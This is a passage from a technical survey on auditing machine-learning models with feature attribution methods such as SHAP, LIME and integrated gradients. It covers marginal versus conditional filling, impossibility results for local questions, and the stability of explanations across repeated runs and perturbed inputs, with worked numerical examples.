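Lundberg, Erion and colleagues rank variables for the whole model by averaging each variable's absolute SHAP values over all cases. Absolute values are necessary because positive and negative scores tend to cancel. If a model predicts $2x$, and $x$ is 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, the scores are 2 and −2. Their average is 0, but their average absolute value is 2. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues score each word by the square root of the sum of its absolute LIME coefficients over the documents.

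Averaging a variable's scores across people can hide a large effect on the predictions for a few of them. A variable that scores 10 for one patient in a hundred and 0 for the others has the same average as one that scores 0.1 for everybody. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues therefore also plot each person's score as a dot. In their model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, many medical measurements had unusually large scores for a few people, always towards higher risk. Ribeiro and colleagues instead pick a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the important variables, so that a person can read each one.

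SHAP rankings do not measure the same thing as permutation importance. SHAP values divide the model's output among the variables, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose the model predicts $2x$ but the label has nothing to do with $x$. The average absolute SHAP value of $x$ is still positive, but its permutation importance is zero because shuffling $x$ does not change the expected error. An auditor who looks only for variables that improve accuracy would miss $x$, even though the model uses it.

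Shapley values can also divide a model's error among its input variables. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, after deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but its starting point was clear in the share of the error attributed to one of the two rooms.

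### How to fill in an absent variable

To compute $v(S)$, the auditor needs the model's output when some variables are unknown. Most models cannot run with blanks, so something has to go into the empty places. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three usual choices. A single baseline value is the simplest. Marginal filling draws the absent variables from the data independently of the known ones, and conditional filling draws them from cases that agree with the known ones:

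$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent variables. Like ordinary shuffling, marginal filling can produce pregnant men. Conditional filling cannot.

In the copied-variable example, the scores depend on whether the filling is marginal or conditional. When $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, every model predicts 2, and the average prediction is 0. For model A with marginal filling, revealing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and revealing $x_2$ never changes it, so the scores are 2 and 0. With conditional filling, revealing $x_2 = 1$ also reveals that $x_1 = 1$, which raises the expected output to 2. Whichever variable is revealed first therefore gets the full 2 and the other gets nothing, so each scores 1 when averaged over the two orders.

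| Scores for ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Model A: $2x_1$ | Model B: $x_1 + x_2$ | Model C: $2x_2$ | $10x_1 - 8x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (10, −8) |
| Conditional | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The conditional scores are the same for every model and give $x_2$ credit in model A, which doesn't use it. The problem is milder when the variables are not exact copies. If they are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, model A's conditional scores are $2-\rho$ and $\rho$, so the unused variable's score equals the correlation. When the variables are independent, the two kinds of filling give the same scores.

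The uniqueness proof does not help with this choice because it takes $v$ as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this point with an example using data from 442 diabetes patients. A linear model used three of the ten variables, but the other seven also got non-zero conditional scores. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden variable could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

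Conditional scores are also hard to estimate, because the true conditional distribution is usually unknown. If the estimate uses exact matches and no other patient in the data shares any of this patient's measurements, revealing any one of them identifies the patient. The first variable revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every variable the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that tiny amounts of noise in the measurements were enough to cause this. Counting similar patients as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar patients must be to count. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries large pretrained models for this estimate.

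### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling. Because that was difficult to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the variables are independent, which amounts to marginal filling. Others then worked on better approximations, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal filling was the right method in the first place.

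The argument for marginal filling is that a model's inputs cause its output, however the real things they describe are related. Marginal filling finds the effect of one input by setting it to a value while the others keep their usual distribution, because setting one number in a computer's memory does not change the others. Observing the value, by contrast, also gives information about the other inputs, and a conditional score mixes that information with the input's own effect.

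Janzing and colleagues supported this view with simulations in which marginal scores came closer than conditional scores to the correct answer for linear models. They defined the correct answer as $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, which is the marginal score itself for a linear model, so the comparison was almost bound to favor marginal scores. The causal argument is the better reason to accept their view.

Supporters of conditional filling reply that marginal filling runs the model on combinations that never occur. *shapr* says the model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance, and *InstaSHAP* adds that marginal scores overemphasise a model's algebraic form. In the last column of the table, for example, $10x_1 - 8x_2$ gives the same prediction as model A on every real case, but its marginal scores are five times as large, with a negative score offsetting the positive one. This repeats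 the dispute about shuffling, except that conditional permutation importance gave both copies a score of zero, whereas conditional Shapley values split the credit between them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal and conditional scores suit different purposes. For a bank's loan decisions, they favour marginal scores, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression on records from a lending website, ranked each applicant's variables by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. As with Janzing's test, this was nearly bound to happen, since setting a variable to its average removes exactly its marginal score from the model's log odds.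 The result does confirm that an applicant who relies on conditional scores may change something the model ignores.

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the patients, not any one model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one variable from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

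Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional scores to check for bias. They trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. Body mass index still received a conditional score because it correlates with the other variables. An auditor could look for proxies by computing such a score for a protected attribute that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can also detect proxies.

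Marginal scores are better for auditing which variables a model uses, because they can distinguish model A from model C. Conditional scores are better for examining what information the predictions carry. For people who know how the variables affect one another, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another option, in which setting one variable also changes the variables it affects. Papers use the word "interventional" in different senses. Chen and colleagues use it for marginal filling, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the version that follows real-world causes. The tree method of Lundberg, Erion and colleagues originally used a form of conditional filling by default, and Janzing and colleagues report that the SHAP software later changed. An audit report should therefore state the formula as well as the method's name.

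### What the Bank of England staff experiment measured

In June 2026 Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff, published *Explainability in machine learning*, a test of attribution methods, on the Bank's staff blog. They generated artificial data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 variables. The variables were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few stronger links, which is typical of economic data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the variables plus noise.

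The study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. It ranked the variables with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one variable varies. It compared each ranking with the order of the true weights and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

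The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If the most important of ten variables drops to last place and the other nine keep their order, the correlation is 0.45. Agreement for the top ten was close to 1 when the variables were independent. When they were correlated, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three most important variables fell far down the list or out of the top ten.

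Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable guides to what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment compares the scores with the process that generated the data, not with what each fitted model computes, so it doesn't quite show this. If the true process uses only $x_1$ and the fitted model is model C, a correct explanation of the model would rank $x_2$ first, but the test would count that as an error. Low agreement could mean that the attribution method misdescribes the model, or that it correctly describes a model that differs from the process. Using weights as the standard of comparison can also cause disagreement, since a variable with a large weight may hardly vary and so have little effect on predictions.

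A fitted model can rely on variables that play no part in the process that generated the data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant variables. The model was using those variables, so an accurate explanation has to report them. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues kept marginal scores but replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated variables. The ranking then recovered more of the true genes, so at least some of the original error had come from the model.

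Cickovic and Serafino could separate the causes by also scoring each ranking against the fitted model. This is easy for the linear regression, whose coefficients can be read directly. For the others, they could change the inputs and record how the output responds. Until somebody does this, the experiment is a good reason not to read an attribution ranking as a list of what causes loan defaults, but it gives much less evidence about whether the ranking describes the lender's model.

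Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting scores for groups of related variables, and this advice applies whatever the source of the error. In the copied example, revealing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together raises the expected output from 0 to 2 in every model, with either kind of filling, so the group's score is always 2. However, that score cannot show which of the two databases the model depends on.

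## Whether an attribution score shows that a model responds to a variable

SHAP and integrated gradients scores compare a prediction with a baseline, which may be far from the case at hand, while readers want to know what the model does close to that case. A high score therefore does not show that changing the variable would change the prediction, and a score of zero does not show that it would not, although readers usually assume both.

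A model with a single variable makes this easy to see. A lone variable gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline:

$$\phi = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

The model $f(x) = x^2$ has an average output of 1/3 over a baseline that is uniform between −1 and 1. At $x = 0.577$ the output is also 1/3, so the attribution score for $x$ is zero. But the slope at that point is about 1.15, and raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output from 0.33 to 0.46.

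An attribution score can also be nonzero where small changes in the variable have no effect on the output. Suppose the output is 0 when $x$ is negative and 1 when it is positive, and the average output is 0.5. At $x = 0.5$ the output is 1, so the score, which is the output minus the average, is 0.5. Yet moving $x$ anywhere between 0 and 1 does not change the output.

Both scores are correct as comparisons with the average. Switching to a single baseline value doesn't help. Integrated gradients for $x^2$ from a baseline of −0.577 to the case at 0.577 also give zero, because the output is the same at both points.

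### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no way of reading the scores can avoid examples like these in general. Their argument has five premises.

1. The auditor's question is local. It asks whether the output changes when one variable moves within a stated range around its present value, or whether raising the variable raises or lowers the output.
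2. The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, with $X$ drawn from the baseline.
3. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each variable gets the score that its own function would get alone.
4. The class of possible models is moderately rich. It includes models that behave one way near the case and another way further off, as neural networks can.
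5. Part of the baseline lies outside the range in the question.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal filling are both complete and linear. SHAP with conditional filling breaks the third premise when variables are correlated, because it gives credit to an unused copy of a variable that the model uses. Breaking that premise gives it no advantage here, because the one-variable examples apply to it unchanged.

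Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's reading of the scores as a hypothesis test. The auditor has some rule that turns scores into a verdict, "responds" or "does not respond". It can be a threshold or anything more elaborate, and it may include an element of chance. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule returns "responds" for a model that does respond, and specificity is the probability that it returns "does not respond" for a model that does not. Each is the figure for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem is then

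$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the model and guesses "responds" at random 80% of the time does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2.

The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the case but get the same scores. In an example with the same uniform baseline, the case is $x = 0.5$ and the question is about the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which contains 10% of the baseline. The first model outputs 1 throughout this range. The second rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 across it, so it also outputs 1 at the case and averages 1 over the range. If both models average $a$ over the rest of the baseline, both have an overall average of $0.1 + 0.9a$ and a score of $1 - (0.1 + 0.9a) = 0.9(1-a)$. This score is zero when $a = 1$ and 0.9 when $a = 0$, and other values of $a$ can produce any other score.

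Any rule receives the same score from the flat model and the sloped one, so it returns "responds" with the same probability, $q$, for both. Its sensitivity can't exceed $q$ and its specificity can't exceed $1-q$, which gives the inequality. More variables don't rescue the rule. By linearity, a separate adjustable function for each variable can produce any list of scores, whatever the model does near the case. Nor does more computing power help, because the scores in this argument are exact. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns the ranking of correlated variables across retrained models.)

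One response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity from the usual list of axioms. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A gradient gives the exact answer to the local question if the model is linear over the whole range the auditor asks about, but otherwise it can fail. In the step example, the gradient at 0.5 is zero. That is right for a move of 0.1 but wrong for a move of −0.6, which takes $x$ past the step.

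### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The theorem's guarantee concerns the worst model in a class, so an attribution method could fail on that model and still work on nearly every network that anyone trains. It does work on some classes. In a linear model with independent variables, a variable's score is zero only if its weight is zero or its value is exactly average.

Attribution scores can be uninformative on average as well as in the worst case. In the pair of models above, suppose that $a$ varies from model to model independently of whether the model is flat or sloped near the case. The scores then carry no information about the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result as well as the worst-case one. In practice, how informative the scores are depends on how closely a trained network's behaviour near a case is tied to its behaviour further away, which is an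 empirical question.

The experiments used eight data sets, with ten retrained networks for each and 20 test examples per network, or 1,600 pairs of network and example. One task, detecting spurious variables, meant deciding from the scores whether a network responds to a given variable. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME did better in some tests, probably because both examine the model near the example, and the task concerns the model's behavior there. Their advantage was not general enough to make either method a safe default.

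These experiments largely overcome the objection that the theorem applies only to contrived functions. They don't show that attribution is useless for every network, and ten networks trained on the same data are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The task was also easier than a real search for spurious cues, because the experimenters had already chosen what to test for.

### Questions about the whole model

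Many audits are instead meant to answer a global question, such as whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex anywhere. The theorem does not apply to this question, and attribution scores are more useful for answering it. With marginal filling, a variable that the model ignores everywhere gets a score of zero in every case. A non-zero score, if computed exactly, therefore proves that the model uses the variable somewhere. In the $x^2$ example, the score is zero at 0.577, but its average absolute value over the baseline is about 0.26.

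An average score of zero is less conclusive. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model of two variables whose data all lie on a ring. The output depends on the first variable, but that variable's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Marginal filling also runs the model on points off the ring, and the researchers used an optimisation program to choose outputs at those points that made the contributions cancel on the ring.

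Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. The auditor then averages the absolute SHAP values over the shuffled rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a variable's SHAP value is zero over all combinations that this shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on the variable on those combinations. They also proved a result for small scores. If the model has $d$ variables and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that does not use the variable matches the model with a mean squared difference below $d^2\epsilon$.

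With ten variables and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of less than 0.1 in the output. With 50 variables and the same $\epsilon$, the bound is 0.25, which is useless because a function that always outputs 0.5 meets it for any such model. The average also covers shuffled cases, including impossible ones, so the match could be worse on real cases if they make up a small part of the shuffled distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to make the existing practice of discarding variables with SHAP sound, but they do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this. A team that already uses it this way can add the extra shuffle with very little extra work.

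### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the auditor define the question precisely and then test the model directly. For a local question, the auditor chooses a case, a variable, a range of values and the smallest change in output that matters. The auditor then runs the model on several values from the range, with the other variables fixed, and checks whether the output changes by at least that amount.

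This works immediately on the earlier examples. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0.577$, inputs of 0.477 and 0.677 give outputs of 0.23 and 0.46, so the model responds. For the step function at $x = 0.5$, inputs of 0.4 and 0.6 both give 1.

The number of model evaluations a test needs depends mainly on how many variables can move together. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a formula by which testing one variable takes about 5 evaluations, but testing ten variables that move jointly takes about 20,000. Checking 50 variables one at a time in 1,000 cases would need 250,000 evaluations, or roughly four minutes for a model that takes a millisecond to run. Checking ten variables jointly in the same cases would need 20 million evaluations and more than five hours.

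Testing the ten variables one at a time would take only about 50 evaluations per case, but it would miss some joint effects. For example, if a model uses the larger of two copied readings and both are 1, lowering either one alone doesn't change the output, but lowering both does.

A few queries can also miss a response that occurs only in a small part of the variable's range. If the output differs on a share $p$ of the range, $n$ random queries all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.5$, five queries miss it 3% of the time. For $p = 0.01$, they miss it 95% of the time, and getting that down to 5% takes about 300 queries. Querying has an advantage over attribution, because more queries reduce this error but do not make an exact SHAP value less ambiguous.

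### High scores for variables that cannot change the prediction

A separate line of work uses logic to reach a similar conclusion about SHAP. It starts from an exact definition of when a variable matters to one prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out this definition and its consequences. Some sets of variables guarantee the prediction when they keep their present values, whatever values the other variables take. Such a set is minimal if no variable can be removed from it without losing the guarantee. A variable is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

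The smallest example has two variables, each 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the model outputs 1. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$. For the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, keeping $x_1$ fixed guarantees the output but keeping $x_2$ fixed does not, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75. If $x_1$ is revealed first, the expected output rises to 1, and revealing $x_2$ doesn't change it. If $x_2$ is revealed first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and revealing $x_1$ lowers it to 1. The contributions of $x_1$ are therefore 0.25 and −0.25, which average to a Shapley value of 0. Those of $x_2$ are 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25. All the credit goes to $x_2$, which is irrelevant to this prediction because $x_1$ alone fixes it.

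Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no variables into a yes-or-no output for inputs where an irrelevant variable gets a larger score than a relevant one. About 62% of the functions had at least one such input, and the reversal occurred in about 10% of all 1,048,576 combinations of function and input. They also trained decision trees on six public data sets with six to ten variables, where the share of inputs with a reversal ranged from 3% to 59%. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree in which the variable with the largest score is irrelevant.

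The SHAP software introduced further errors. Its ranking of the variables matched the ranking by exact Shapley values on only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs to the six trees.

Some of these reversals seem less serious when examined closely. In one that Huang and Marques-Silva single out, the irrelevant variable, $x_1$, scores −0.172 and the three relevant ones score 0.120 each. The function outputs 1 for every input with $x_1 = 1$, but for only five of the eight inputs with $x_1 = 0$. The input being explained has $x_1 = 0$, but its other three values are enough to guarantee an output of 1. $x_1$ is therefore irrelevant in the sense that changing it could not have altered this output, but the negative score is also right, in that $x_1 = 0$ made a 1 less likely than average.

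Which of the two an auditor should want again depends on the question. Suppose that in the two-variable example $x_1$ records whether a loan applicant has a guarantor and $x_2$ is a protected attribute. An applicant with a guarantor gets the same result whatever the attribute is, so a score of 0.25 for the attribute is a misleading explanation of that decision. But the result for applicants without a guarantor does depend on the attribute, so the non-zero score is useful to an auditor looking for discrimination. The zero for $x_1$ is harder to defend, since it could lead someone asking either question to ignore the variable that determined the result.

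These functions are toy examples whose outputs jump in a few places, unlike the smooth models in common use. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives similar examples that are continuous and have bounded slope, and argues that differentiable versions exist too. One of these models has two variables between 0 and 2 and can produce the same scores, 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, at the point (1, 1). The output there rises with $x_1$ at a rate of 1 just below the point and 2 just above it, but does not change with $x_2$. This is the $x^2$ example with a second variable added. The proofs assume independent, uniformly distributed inputs, and they show that such models exist, not that training tends to produce them.

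Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the expected output with a value $v(S)$ that is 1 if fixing the variables in $S$ guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the two-variable example, $x_1$ then scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0, and in general a variable scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They compared the new scores with SHAP's on eleven data sets, measuring the overlap between the top five variables on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the result as essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement. With SHAP's variables ranked by absolute score, the average overlap ranged from 0.08 to 0.84 on the ten tabular data sets and was 0 on images of handwritten digits. The highest figure came from a data set with only four variables, where the two lists could hardly avoid overlapping.

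The new scores are hard to compute for large models, because a guarantee that a set of variables fixes the prediction must hold for every possible value of the other variables. The software therefore checks only a sample of cases, and a set that fixes the prediction throughout the sample may not fix it for the next applicant.

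## Whether the explanation of one fixed model is stable

An auditor who explains a fixed model's prediction twice may get two different lists of important variables, because the method draws random samples, the input changed slightly, or the second explanation came from a different method. To test the effect of sampling, the auditor reruns the method on the same case with new random numbers. To test sensitivity to the input, the auditor removes the sampling, or fixes the random numbers, and explains slightly altered copies of the case. To compare methods, the auditor runs several on the same case. These tests need to be separate, because if two things change at once, the auditor can't tell which one changed the explanation.

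### Measuring the difference between two explanations

Suppose two SHAP runs explain one loan decision by a model with ten variables.

| Variable | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Savings | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Job | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Age | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Housing | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Five others | 0.010 down to 0.002 | the same |

The two runs agree well by two measures. The Euclidean distance between their scores (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is 0.0045, about 2% of the length of either score vector, and Spearman's rank correlation over all ten variables is 0.88. But the top three variables are loan amount, savings and job in the first run, and loan amount, housing and age in the second. The Jaccard index, which is the number of variables on both lists divided by the number on at least one, is therefore 1/5, or 0.2. If an applicant were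 given only the top three reasons, two of them would depend on which run was used.

Conversely, if the top three stay in place and the other seven reverse their order, the overlap is 1 and the rank correlation falls to 0.32. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution method, reports both kinds of measure because they measure different things. Overlap also depends on the length of the list. In the loan example, a list of one variable or of five would be the same in both runs, whereas a list of three includes only some of the four variables with nearly equal scores.

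### Repeated runs of SHAP

Many SHAP programs replace left-out variables with values from a sample of past cases, called the background, so the scores change when the sample does. In a linear model with independent variables, a variable's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. For example, two variables might each have weight 1 and standard deviation 1, with exact scores of 0.50 and 0.45 for some case. With 100 background cases, each average is typically off by 0.1, which is twice the gap between the scores, and 36% of runs rank the two variables in the wrong order. With 1,600 background cases, the share falls to 8%.

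Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation on four data sets: 988 German loan applicants, 392 patients tested for diabetes, the incomes of 45,960 people in Virginia, and 45,000 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. They ran SHAP five times for each case with 100 background cases, a size common in the software's tutorials. On three of the data sets SHAP could try every set of variables, so the variation there should come from the background sample. In one example, a model rejected a German applicant with high confidence. One SHAP run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, and another gave savings, checking account and credit history.

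Hwang and colleagues judged the size of a disagreement against a random baseline. They scrambled one ranking twice, drawing each scrambled order with probability proportional to $q^m$, where $m is the number of pairs of variables that swapped places. They averaged the disagreement between the two scrambled lists for $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and used the smallest average as the threshold. For the FT-Transformer, between 24% and 49% of pairs of rankings exceeded the top-three threshold, depending on the data set. No measurable share exceeded the corresponding threshold for distance.

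Two top-three lists "exceed the baseline" as soon as they differ in one variable, because a single difference gives a disagreement (1 minus the overlap) of 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.3. Two lists scrambled with $q$ = 0.3 would differ 57% of the time, so the FT-Transformer's explanations, which differed less often, were steadier than the baseline. The distance threshold is more lenient. On Give Me Some Credit it is about 0.125, while sampled explanations were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used all the training data as background.

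The results for the single most important variable don't depend on any baseline, and they are more worrying. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading variable differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on the same FT-Transformer. On the German and diabetes data, however, the usual leading variable came first in 96–97% of runs.

An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they varied more for the confident ones in several models. A likely reason is that the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Only 6.7% of these borrowers got into serious difficulty. If the average predicted risk is 7% and a borrower's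 is 5%, the ten scores must add up to −0.02, and many will be so small and close together that a little noise reorders them.

Replacing SHAP's random background sample with a fixed number of cluster centres makes repeated runs nearly agree with each other, but not with the explanation that uses all the data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three lists made with cluster centres differed from the full-data list, compared with 6% for random samples. The cluster centres define a different baseline, so these scores aren't wrong, but they don't measure what the auditor set out to measure. Fixing the random seed is no better, because every run then repeats the same sampling error. Using a larger background or averaging several runs reduces the error but takes more computing time. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

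An auditor who runs an explanation method several times can also work out how much of its variable ranking to trust. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run a method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each variable's score. The separation between two variables is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover. They find the longest list of top variables in which every pair has a separation of at least 0.9. If the scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, two variables reach 0.9 when their average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the linear example, separating scores of 0.50 and 0.45 this well would take roughly 2,900 background cases.

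On four data sets, SHAP was usually at least as stable as LIME by this measure. SHAP did not vary at all on two of them, probably because every run used the same background data, so the result does not contradict the variation that Hwang and colleagues found. For an audit, it is more useful to test whether the top variables separate as a group from the rest, whatever their order. For LIME on customer-churn data, the top six variables separated in about 60% of cases but the top four in only about 30%, so reporting six would be safer there than reporting four.

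### Small changes to the input

Recorded incomes contain rounding errors and photographs contain noise, so an auditor may want to know whether such details change the explanation. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, added about 3% random noise to the numerical variables in data on customers, loans and employees. They explained 20 altered copies of each case with the exact SHAP method for trees, which removes sampling variation. Their score is

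$$1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\overline{|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')|}}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the SHAP score of variable $j$, $x'$ is an altered copy of the case $x$, the bar is an average over the copies, and the weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 divided by the variable's rank. The weights are meant to make changes at the top of the list count most. Even so, the two loan explanations above would score 0.99, because the measure still depends on the size of the changes and not on who makes the top three.

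Average stability scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, and models of similar accuracy could differ widely. On the employee data, one type of boosted-tree model scored 0.936. When Văduva and colleagues added artificial cases of the rarer outcome to its training data, its accuracy rose slightly, from 0.864 to 0.874, but its stability score fell to 0.700. The score partly reflects how much the predictions themselves change. The rank correlation between explanation stability and prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other models.

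If a small change to the input changes the prediction, the explanation should change too. In the earlier step example, moving $x$ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output from 0 to 1 and the SHAP score from −0.5 to 0.5. Both scores are correct, and they differ because the model is fragile at that point. An audit must therefore exclude such pairs before attributing instability to the explanation method. Suppose 200 of 1,000 altered cases get a new prediction, with an average overlap of 0.2 between the old and new explanations, while the other 800 have an overlap of 0.9. The average over all cases is 0.76. Reporting the 0.9 overlap for unchanged predictions, along with the fact that 80% of predictions were unchanged, is more informative.

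In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) took about 70,000 images and rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to them. They compared the explanations before and after each change only if the network still chose the same class. Without this filter, up to 99% of pairs in some conditions would have contained explanations of different predictions. A 20-pixel shift preserved the prediction in only 0.1% of pairs on average.

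Most models in use would probably lose far fewer pairs to filtering, because the researchers trained these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and did not adapt them to the two other image collections. For one of those, they attached a new final layer, apparently without training it. The reported figures also conflict. On average, 63.3% of ImageNet pairs supposedly kept their prediction, but the highest rates given for the five kinds of change average only 41%. The case for filtering does not depend on the exact numbers. This study kept pairs in which the class stayed the same but the model's confidence dropped sharply, and a stricter filter would discard those too.

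Among the remaining pairs, the most stable method was Grad-CAM, which scores the cells of a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, using a late layer of the network. Its rank correlation on ImageNet was about 0.93, against 0.21 for integrated gradients. (The study rescales correlations so that 0.5 means none; these figures are converted back.) Some of this advantage comes from the grid, because a cell 32 pixels wide smooths over small changes. The comparison is also flawed for rotated and shifted images, because it matches the two maps pixel by pixel without first realigning them. This lowers the score of a map that correctly follows the object, and would give a perfect score to one that always highlights the centre of the picture.

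A large change in the explanation can be right even when the prediction hardly changes. In the earlier model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero, let $x_1 = 1$. If $x_2$ falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the output falls only from 1 to 0.99, but integrated gradients move all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. This matches the model's behaviour, because only the smaller variable affects the output near each point. Shapley values are more stable here because they split the credit equally both times, but they don't show which variable would change the prediction.

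### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues drew attention to in 2022 as "the disagreement problem". They compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the disagreements.

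Many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, as SHAP and a narrow LIME setting did for the patient with a fever and a cough. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to choices that reports often leave out, such as the baseline and how a method fills in absent variables.

Before counting a disagreement between methods as instability, an auditor should have them explain the same output, either the probability or the log odds, and use the same baseline where they need one. The auditor should then repeat each method, because two methods may differ no more than two runs of the same method do. If a difference remains, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct. That is true of the scores in general, but an auditor with a specific question about the model can test it directly.

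Agreement between methods is weak evidence too, because they can share a blind spot, as SHAP and integrated gradients did in the $x^2$ example.

### Explanations that never change

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index of $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation under small disturbances. The paper also tests an explanation that returns the same scores for every input. It got a perfect 1.0 for stability over time but had no predictive use, with an $R^2$ of −0.0002, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average. An explanation from the model's gradients scored 0.21 for stability but had an $R^2$ of 0.87.

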